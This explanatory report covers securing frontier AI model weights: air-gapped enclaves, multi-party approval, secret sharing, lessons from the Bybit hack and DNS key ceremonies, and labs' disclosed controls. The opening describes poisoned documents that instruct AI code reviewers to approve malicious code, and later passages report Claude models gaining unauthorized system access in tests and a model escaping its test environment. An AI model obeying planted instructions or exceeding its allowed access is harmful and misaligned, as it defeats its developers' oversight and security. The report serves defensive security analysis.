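An air gap does not make incoming data safe. Text that looks harmless to a person can teach a model a hidden behaviour during training, or give instructions to a model that reads it later. Thiergart and colleagues worry especially about models that review code and do security work inside the network. A malicious document could cause such a model to approve a bad program, and an attacker could pair the document with a tampered software package that exploits the approval.

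Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. It moves on only after passing screening, which has to cover text, images, sound, video, code and structured data. Despite the physical separation, the decision to let data through depends on software that must interpret hostile input, the kind of software an attacker would most like to target. According to the draft, the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and it is an open question whether it ever will be.

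This weakness matters less for theft than for sabotage, because a corrupted research result does harm without any data leaving the building. A poisoned document might cause a model inside the enclave to help a thief, but the model would still have to get the weights past the cap on outgoing data and across the air gap. The assumption of full software compromise already covers a model that helps the thief and has complete control of the computers.

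### Training across several sites

Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether one model can train in several enclaves at once if large transfers between them must go on encrypted disks. The disks can carry plenty of data, since one 100-terabyte case a day averages over nine gigabits a second, as much as a fast network cable.

With a training step every ten seconds and one delivery a day, each site would take 8,640 steps before receiving anything from the others, about 17 times as many as in the earlier DiLoCo example. The sites' copies of the model would diverge during that time, and averaging them might undo much of the training.

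The daily exchange of disks that the draft mentions is meant for reinforcement learning. That is a sensible place to start, because much of the computing goes into producing attempts at a task, which separate sites can do without communicating. Each site could spend a day producing attempts with the previous day's weights, then send the attempts off for the next update. But a model learns less reliably from attempts made by an older version of itself, and new copies of the weights would have to be guarded in transit every day.

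The alternative is to link the enclaves by cable and trust the encryption. The draft would protect nearby cables with hardened pipes and alarms even when the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the usual rule for rooms that hold classified information. Nobody can guard a thousand kilometres of cable that way. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several certified encryptors in a row would protect such a link against a state. They have asked for security analysis of these links and for new ways to train without them.

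## Cases of shared approval for releasing weights

An air gap stops remote intruders, but employees still carry disks across it, and anyone allowed to do this alone could take the weights out. Shared approval requires two or more people to consent to an action. It protects against one corrupt or careless employee, or a thief who has stolen one employee's account. How well it works against an intruder who controls the software depends on what the approvers see and where their approvals are combined.

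| Form | How it works | What an intruder with full software control can do |
|---|---|---|
| Two people present | Nobody may enter the room or touch the machine alone | Little, unless software runs the doors or gives the pair their instructions |
| Two approvals in a system | One employee submits a request and another accepts it, usually on a web page | Forge both approvals or bypass the application |
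| Several signatures | Each approver signs the request with a secret key on a personal device, and another device counts the valid signatures | Trick the approvers into signing a different request |
| Split key | A set number of holders must combine their parts to produce the decryption key | Trick the holders, or copy the key if they combine the parts on an ordinary computer |

### Splitting a key among three people

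The simple way to split a key is into two strings that are useless apart, but if either holder loses a string, nobody can recover the key. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a scheme that can tolerate a lost string, because any two of three holders, or any other chosen number, can recover the key.

The scheme works because two points determine a straight line but one does not. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 11, so counting goes back to 0 after 10.

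Suppose the secret is 7. The device that creates the shares picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x.

| Holder | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |

Holders 2 and 3 can see that the line rises from 2 to 5 in one step, so its slope is 3. Going back two steps from holder 2's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 2 get a slope of 2 − 10 = −8, which is also 3 modulo 11, and one step back from 10 gives 7 again.

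Working alone, holder 2 knows only that the secret plus twice the slope equals 2. The slope would be 1 if the secret were 0, 6 if it were 1, and 7 if it were 10. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so holder 2 has learned nothing about the secret.

For a 256-bit key, the prime has to be larger than 2²⁵⁶. To require three holders, the scheme replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds use more complicated curves. The device that creates the shares handles the whole key, so it needs the same protected hardware as the device that joins them, such as a hardware security module.

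### Three signatures on a false request

Signatures and split keys don't help if the approvers don't know what they are approving. In February 2025, thieves exploited this to steal about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that moving the money required three signatures and that the loss included 401,347 ether.

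Bybit collected those signatures through a website run by another company, Safe. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) summarises the findings of Safe and the security company Mandiant. On February 4, one of Safe's developers downloaded a malicious project, probably after being tricked into it. The attackers took over the developer's laptop and hijacked sessions already logged in to Safe's cloud account, which got them past multi-factor authentication. Between February 19 and 21, they added malicious code to Safe's website.

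Rivas and colleagues worked out what the code did:

1. It checked whether the user was handling Bybit's wallet, and left the site working normally for everyone else.
2. It saved a copy of the genuine request.
3. It sent a different request to the signer's device.
4. After the signer approved, it put the genuine request back on the page next to the new signature, so the next signer would see nothing unusual.

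The substituted request replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one belonging to the attackers, who could then empty it. The request looked like a call to a standard payment function named "transfer".

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives thought they were approving a routine transfer, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). In CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said that he signed last, that Safe's website showed the correct address, and that he did not check the details on his separate signing device. Checking might not have revealed the attack, because Rivas and colleagues found that such devices show either nothing meaningful or technical fields that are easy to misread, and Bybit had signed a similar, legitimate request in January. The attackers put clean files back on Safe's website two minutes after the theft, according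 to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

The attackers did not need to steal or forge any of the three signatures, because all three signers relied on the same website, which showed them a false page. For the same reason, the second and third signatures added very little protection, and requiring ten signatures from people using that website would have added little more.

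Rivas and colleagues suggest using a wallet that can only make simple payments, so that a signing device could display each request in plain words. They also suggest a separate service that checks requests against fixed rules. An approver's device for releasing weights could similarly offer a short list of operations and show only the model, the destination and the amount of data. The device needs its own screen and must not accept new software from the network.

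A theft from Drift, another cryptocurrency exchange, in April 2026 shows that approvals also need an expiry date. BlockSec (2026) reports that the attackers got two of five authorised signers to sign malicious requests in advance, using a feature that kept the signatures valid indefinitely, and later used them to take about $285 million. *Drift Loses $285 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Drift as saying that the attack exploited no flaw in its programs. An approval to export weights should therefore specify one exact operation and expire within hours, by a clock that an intruder cannot change.

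### Signing ceremonies for the internet's root keys

The organisations that run DNS, the internet's naming system, sign its records so that computers can detect forged ones. All these signatures ultimately depend on one root key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the key to stay in hardware security modules inside guarded facilities. To activate a module, three of seven officers must insert their smartcards one at a time and stay while it is active. The officers cannot be affiliated with the organisations that run the root.

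Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy, so the protection comes from controlling who can get the cards. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, each officer's deposit box opens only with two keys, one held by the officer and the other by the ceremony administrator. The administrator cannot enter the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness. Misusing the root key would therefore take both three officers and members of staff.

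CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) says the ceremonies take place every three months. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records one in California on August 12. The organisers allowed four hours, kept the next day free in case of problems, and broadcast the event live. They also published the script, footage from three cameras, the logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system.

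The ceremony still relies on software, because nobody can check a digital signature by hand. But the operating system is public, so outsiders can examine it on their own computers before trusting it. Packet Clearing House runs a similar ceremony. Its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014) has the administrator read out a fingerprint of the start-up disc while an outside witness writes it down. The laptop apparently calculates the fingerprint while running from that same disc, so a malicious disc could make it display the expected fingerprint. The written record becomes useful when someone checks the disc on a different machine.

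Developers could copy most of this for weights, but not the openness, because a live broadcast of a weight export would reveal where the weights were going and who was carrying them. Outside witnesses with security clearance could replace some of the public scrutiny.

### Two-person rules for nuclear weapons

The US military does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. This second requirement is easy to neglect in an office, where a manager may approve a technical request without understanding it.

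To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control centre compare the order with sealed codes from a safe that has a separate lock for each of them. They then turn their launch switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to operate, and a second crew in another control centre normally has to do the same. Only carrying out the order requires more than one person, since the president can give it alone.

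The rules rely on locks, distance, sealed paper and training as well as electronics. A compromised computer could send the officers a false order, but it could not change the codes in the safe. Approvers of weight exports could likewise compare a request with a printed list of approved sites and chips.

People can still neglect such checks. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that the missiles had nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the mistake. Several teams had skipped or rushed checks that should have caught it.

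### Which decisions about weights can wait

Shared approval suits rare decisions with serious consequences. The frequencies below are rough guesses, except those in the last two rows, which follow from the failure rates and traffic estimates in earlier sections.

| Event | How often | Can it wait for two people? | What they should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights to a new site | A few times a year | Yes, for days | The model, the receiving chips and the couriers |
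| Exporting a checkpoint, a snapshot saved during training | Weekly | Yes, for hours | The file's fingerprint and destination |
| Raising the egress limit | Rarely | Yes, for days | The old and new limits, and when the change ends |
| Loading new code into a weight enclave | Daily | Usually, for hours | That the code is the version reviewers tested |
| Restarting an accelerator after a fault | 25 times a day at a site with 100,000 accelerators | Only if approvers are always on duty | That the chip is on the approved list |
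| Answering a customer's request | Thousands of times a second | No | Nothing individually |

If two people had to approve every answer, a service with 500 million answers a day would need about 35,000 approvers working eight-hour shifts, even if each approver spent only one second on an answer. People can instead approve the serving program and the cap on outgoing data, but the hardware has to enforce those decisions on every request. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the approved program needs no further approval.

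New code is the hardest item for people to judge. Approvers can use a fingerprint to confirm that a program is the one reviewers tested, but not that it is safe. A compromised computer that builds the program from its source code could also insert something that isn't in the source. Two teams can guard against this by building the program on separate machines and comparing the results.

Actions that reduce the danger should need only one person. A guard who sees weights leaving should be able to cut the link immediately, and only reconnecting it should require a second person's approval.

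### Weights in use

A split key protects a stored copy of the weights because nobody can read it until enough holders cooperate. But once the accelerator has the key and decrypts the weights, the holders no longer control them. The model would keep running even if the holders withdrew their parts of the key. Officers at a root-key ceremony can stay until the module is switched off, but holders would have to stay day and night to oversee a model that serves customers.

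In principle, servers can compute with weights that stay split between them. Suppose a weight of 5 is split into 9 and 7, which add up to 5 modulo 11. For an input of 2, one server computes 9 × 2 = 7 and the other computes 7 × 2 = 3, both modulo 11. The results add up to 10, which is 5 × 2, although neither server knew the weight.

Real models are much harder to run this way. Anyone who sees the input 2 and the result 10 can work out that the weight is 5, so the servers must keep the intermediate results split too. Multiplying two split numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and steps such as finding the largest number in a list require many more.

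PUMA, a 2023 system that divides the work among three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight Llama model, so a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. Researchers have since built faster systems, but even a thousandfold improvement would leave customers waiting two and a half minutes for that answer, and a model with a trillion weights is over 100 times larger than the one tested. The method is currently impractical for serving leading models.

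Shared approval protects the weights only if an intruder cannot take over all the servers. A single exploit could compromise three machines with the same operating system and the same administrators, so the machines would need different software and separate staff.

### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues cover shared approval in two controls. AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", requires two people to approve sensitive commands, especially those involving protected models or their keys. Each developer decides which commands count as sensitive. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian, someone at the highest of the draft's five clearance levels. The other can apparently have a lower clearance.

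PE-2(3) contains the two-person rule for Red Zones. Only custodians may enter without an escort, so even people one clearance level below need one.

Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization particularly important because private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. They would rescreen custodians every 13 months, but doubt that private vetting is good enough against the strongest states. An attacker with a budget of $1 billion can afford to recruit both of the people needed to authorize a release.

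The government standard behind the draft suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Suppose a developer has 20 custodians and two of them are corrupt. If custodians can choose who gives the second approval, the corrupt two can choose each other. If the system picks the second person at random, a corrupt custodian has a one in 19 chance of getting the other, and an honest colleague sees the suspicious request each time the attempt fails. The random choice has to happen on equipment that the intruder does not control.

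A developer could also meet AC-3(2) with an ordinary approval workflow, but that would fail if all the software were compromised. Anthropic already has two-party controls for some access to its weights, and whether they would fail in the same way depends on how they are enforced.

### Delay, night shifts and lost keys

Keeping one approver on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each person works perhaps 35 of them after holidays and training. Keeping two on duty takes about ten, and a developer with four sites that each need their own pair would have to employ about 40. Every extra approver is also another person for an attacker to bribe or threaten. Approving exports only during office hours would take fewer people, but urgent work might have to wait until morning.

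Frequent approvals also become routine. Someone who has approved 25 ordinary restarts a day for a year is unlikely to read the next request carefully. Zhou, for example, approved what looked like a routine transfer. A developer could let hardware restart known chips automatically and ask people only when a new chip is added to the list of known chips. Managers could also send occasional false requests to check whether approvers reject them.

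Requiring more holders to recover a key makes theft harder but increases the risk of losing the key. IANA requires five of seven shares to recover the keys that protect its backups, so it can lose up to two shares and still recover those keys. If each holder had an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, a group that needed five of its seven holders would be unable to act about 2.6% of the time. Needing only three would reduce that to about 0.02%, but a thief would also need only three shares. IANA checks every year that its holders still have their shares, and it has separate plans for losing up to four shares and for losing more.

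If a developer permanently lost the key to the only remaining copy of a model's weights, it would have to train the model again. While a working copy exists, the developer can encrypt it under a new key, so a yearly check should leave time to recover from most losses.

Holders can also become unavailable together. In February 2020, a lock on one of the safes failed before a root-key ceremony. A job meant to take a few hours took two days of drilling, and the ceremony went ahead because three officers could stay longer, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). Two months later, the pandemic stopped officers from travelling, so four of them sent in their deposit-box keys and staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) explains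 that the keys went to different employees and that the officers took part remotely.

The arrangement kept the internet's root working, but for that ceremony employees of one organisation physically controlled everything needed to use the key. ICANN also produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that it would not need another ceremony that year. A developer could prepare for a similar emergency by naming cleared substitutes from outside the company beforehand, but it could not safely approve nine months of weight exports in advance, because an intruder would then have nine months to misuse the approvals.

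## What developers have disclosed and what security reviews found

Anthropic requires two employees to agree before anyone gets access to its model weights, and it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It introduced both controls in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, its own tier of stricter safeguards for more capable models, which is separate from RAND's SL3. The public knows about these controls mainly because Anthropic disclosed them, and most of what it knows about how other developers protect weights also comes from the developers themselves.

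According to Anthropic's full report on ASL-3, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of the company's systems would find it very hard to take the weights before anyone noticed. It also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks. Setting up the limits was immediately useful because it required staff to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

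### Ten controls and what enforces them

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the limits among ten notable controls on weights and no longer calls them preliminary. The table shows how much each description reveals about enforcement.

| Control | What it does | What enforces it, as far as the description shows |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Slows transfers out of sensitive environments | "Network-level" restrictions, which could mean a slow physical link or a router setting |
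| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | An automated system, so probably software; Anthropic withheld some details |
| Approved software only | Blocks all other programs on employees' devices | Software on each device |
| Hardware security keys | Protect logins against fake login pages | A hardware token, which software checks |
| Approved devices only | Keeps other devices from logging in to systems with weights | Not stated |
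| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Policy settings in the cloud provider's software |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud users log in again every hour | Software |
| Network segmentation | Separates more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | Not stated |
| Central monitoring | Searches combined logs for suspicious patterns | Software |
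| Location rules | Reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks | Apparently policy settings |

Only the security keys clearly involve hardware, and they protect the login rather than the weights. An intruder who hijacks a session after the employee has logged in bypasses them, as the Bybit thieves did with Safe's cloud account. The hourly logins limit this somewhat. At the example cap of one terabyte a day, an intruder could send out about 42 gigabytes in an hour, or a twelfth of the compressed half-terabyte model. But an intruder who has fully compromised the software can change the session rules.

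The egress limit is the control most likely to keep working after a full compromise, but the report doesn't say whether it would. The report also doesn't give the size of the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement says that security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. This detection and blocking presumably runs on software, even if there is also a physical limit.

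None of the ten descriptions mentions tamper-responsive hardware, split keys, decrypting weights only inside the accelerator, or rechecking a model's answers. This is weak evidence that Anthropic does not use them, since the company says it has more than 100 controls and has reasons to keep some secret.

### Whom the controls are supposed to stop

Anthropic says ASL-3 aims to stop most non-state attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days.

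That second exclusion made more sense when few groups could find zero-days. Since then, OpenAI's pipeline has built working Linux kernel exploits for roughly $1,280 each. ASL-3 is supposed to stop criminal gangs, but it doesn't cover the kind of attack a gang could carry out with a tool like that.

ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it is meant to stop. Anthropic defines them broadly, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That includes a disgruntled engineer with such access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 seems to offer somewhat less protection. Two-party approval should still make theft harder for such an engineer, though Anthropic does not claim that it would be enough.

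In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic stated more bluntly that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The company added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

The August report also shows how the theft of a widely available model's weights can expose a restricted model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only because of its skill at cyberattacks, while Fable 5 is more widely available. ai.rud.is (2026) points out that the two have identical weights. The difference is that Fable 5 has more classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, without the classifiers.

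According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current safety policy recommends that the industry meet a higher target, RAND's SL4, and protect against insiders, including the chief executive. This recommendation is weaker than a promise to reach SL4 by a certain date.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in June 2024 that its research systems required several people to approve access to storage holding sensitive weights and allowed outgoing network traffic only to approved destinations. Restricting destinations does not limit how much data can leave, and a thief with an account at an approved destination could send the weights there.

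Only one of the measures OpenAI had taken by July 2025, the partial air gap, is clearly physical, and it cannot cover the servers that handle public requests. OpenAI's account of moving its training offline in autumn 2026 is much more detailed, but it is mostly about preventing models from escaping rather than preventing theft.

The companies' safety frameworks contain even less detail about enforcement, because they set goals for future models. Nevo criticised two of them in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and SL2 is not meant to stop organised criminals or insiders. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. DeepMind's framework set higher levels, up to SL4, for models that could automate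 AI research. But a developer could meet any of these levels on paper with controls that are mostly software settings.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. According to the Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, the Financial Times got the rating from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

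Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied both companies' security. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3, which is well below the level needed to stop a state like China.

Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection, but such access might have led to either higher or lower ratings, because it could have revealed secret controls or cases where staff had been allowed to bypass controls. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work.

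The rating is plausible for Anthropic because its own documents put state attackers and many insiders out of scope. Less public material is available to check the rating for OpenAI. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, attacksurfaceai separately judged frontier companies to be broadly at SL3 in 2026, but may have drawn on much of the same public information.

SL3 would probably be an improvement on the security of a few years ago. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a company that advises US agencies, had talked to insiders and found "pitiful" protection against spies at some leading laboratories. The two assessments used different methods, so comparing them cannot show how much has changed.

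Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen said better security would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what employees can access. These measures could slow model development, but Mehta does not estimate by how much.

Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise. That would probably help, but the government also struggles to keep the same attackers out of its own networks. On the day of the Financial Times story, the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI tool called Artex to breach sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify that report either.

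### Incidents and outside tests

Security incidents provide some evidence about companies' controls that the companies would not volunteer. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access had been open for several weeks and had extended to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

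The response was fast, but a tip prompted it rather than an alarm. This matters for egress limits because they only give defenders time to notice a theft. In the earlier example, a thief with 5% of a one-terabyte cap needed ten days to take the model, less time than Mythos Preview was exposed. The comparison is rough because a weight theft would produce far more traffic than a misused key and might set off other alarms.

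Isolation that depends on settings has also failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured, which they could not have done if the environment had been physically disconnected.

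The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing alarming things in August, assuming it did not leave out the worst of them. Outsiders have little way to check that assumption. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about its security incidents, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The extent of that access also matters a great deal for protecting weights.

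METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. No comparable public review covers the appendix on weights.

Anthropic hires outside specialists to attack its systems and says that audits of its first ASL-3 design led to important suggestions, but it has not published the results. Hackers have also tested some products in public. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports on one such effort in a bug-hunting programme. Breaking into a product shows that its software has flaws, but does not test whether anyone could get terabytes of weights past an egress limit.

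No published test has let an outside team try to take weights past any of these controls. Nevo proposes similar tests, in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter using zero-days, physical break-ins and deception. Some tests would start with an employee's login. The most useful test of egress limits would give the attackers full control of the inference servers at the start and measure how much dummy data they could send out. Developers could publish the amount without revealing how the limit works.

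### How soon level 5 could be possible

In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force says it wants American developers to have the option of reaching SL5 "in the coming years". A developer that chose to do so should be able to activate SL5 within three to six months. Thiergart co-leads the group, which has about 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip makers and data centre operators. Taking part doesn't commit a company to adopting anything.

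Six months is enough to change access rules, move staff and post guards, but not to design a new accelerator or build a shielded data centre. Those would have to exist before the developer made its choice. RAND estimated in 2024 that some measures would take five years, which means 2029 if work had started at once. Petrie and Aarne estimate that tamper-protected accelerators would take four to eight years to displace older chips, which means between 2030 and 2034 if serious work began now. Any version of SL5 before then would have to protect ordinary accelerators with sealed racks, guards and strict isolation.

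Nevo's 2025 plan calls for the White House to coordinate a two- to three-year effort across defence, energy, intelligence and research agencies. That period seems to cover developing the tools, and building the full-scale data centres that would follow the pilot sites could easily take longer. The government would own these data centres and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. Nevo thinks government help is necessary partly because agencies already have anti-tamper technology that they have been reluctant to share.

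The Task Force expects that, without a change of course, developers will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The models that most need SL5 protection would then exist before it is available.

### What security costs a company

There are few measured costs, and none of them isolates the cost of protecting weights across a whole company.

| Cost | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
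| Security staff | 5.2% of Anthropic's employees in May 2025 | The company's count, covering all security and related roles |
| Slower serving with confidential computing | 3.9% on average | The chip maker's test of one model |
| Interrupted work | 11 days without training for OpenAI's most capable models | The company's dates, after a model escaped its test environment |
| Spare accelerators in sealed racks | 11% idle | Calculation, for eight spares in a rack of 72 |
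| Full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo's estimate |
| Slower research | No figure | Statements by OpenAI and Rosen |
| Staff unwilling to move to remote sites | No figure | Thiergart's observation |

Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to need 5% to 10% of its employees, so 5.2% only just met its own standard. Most of those people presumably also protect customer data, laptops and cloud accounts, as staff at any large technology company must. Companies have since been recruiting more specialised staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, but such reports don't show how much the companies spend.

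The effect on research probably depends on how strict the controls are. OpenAI reported serious delays after tightening its research environment, while Anthropic said in 2025 that additional checks on code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard restricts researchers much less than an isolated network does.

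Anthropic kept its engineers working quickly partly by having Claude help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. But this adds the model to the trusted computing base, and the SL5 draft warns that attackers could manipulate AI reviewers.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks. Nevo offers two explanations. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its models, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo thinks developing the tools for SL5 would not by itself slow anyone down, because developers could leave them unused until they were needed. Using them would be costly. Neuberger thinks the government should require the companies to do more. A requirement that applied to all of them would remove the competitive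 disadvantage, but only among companies under the same government.
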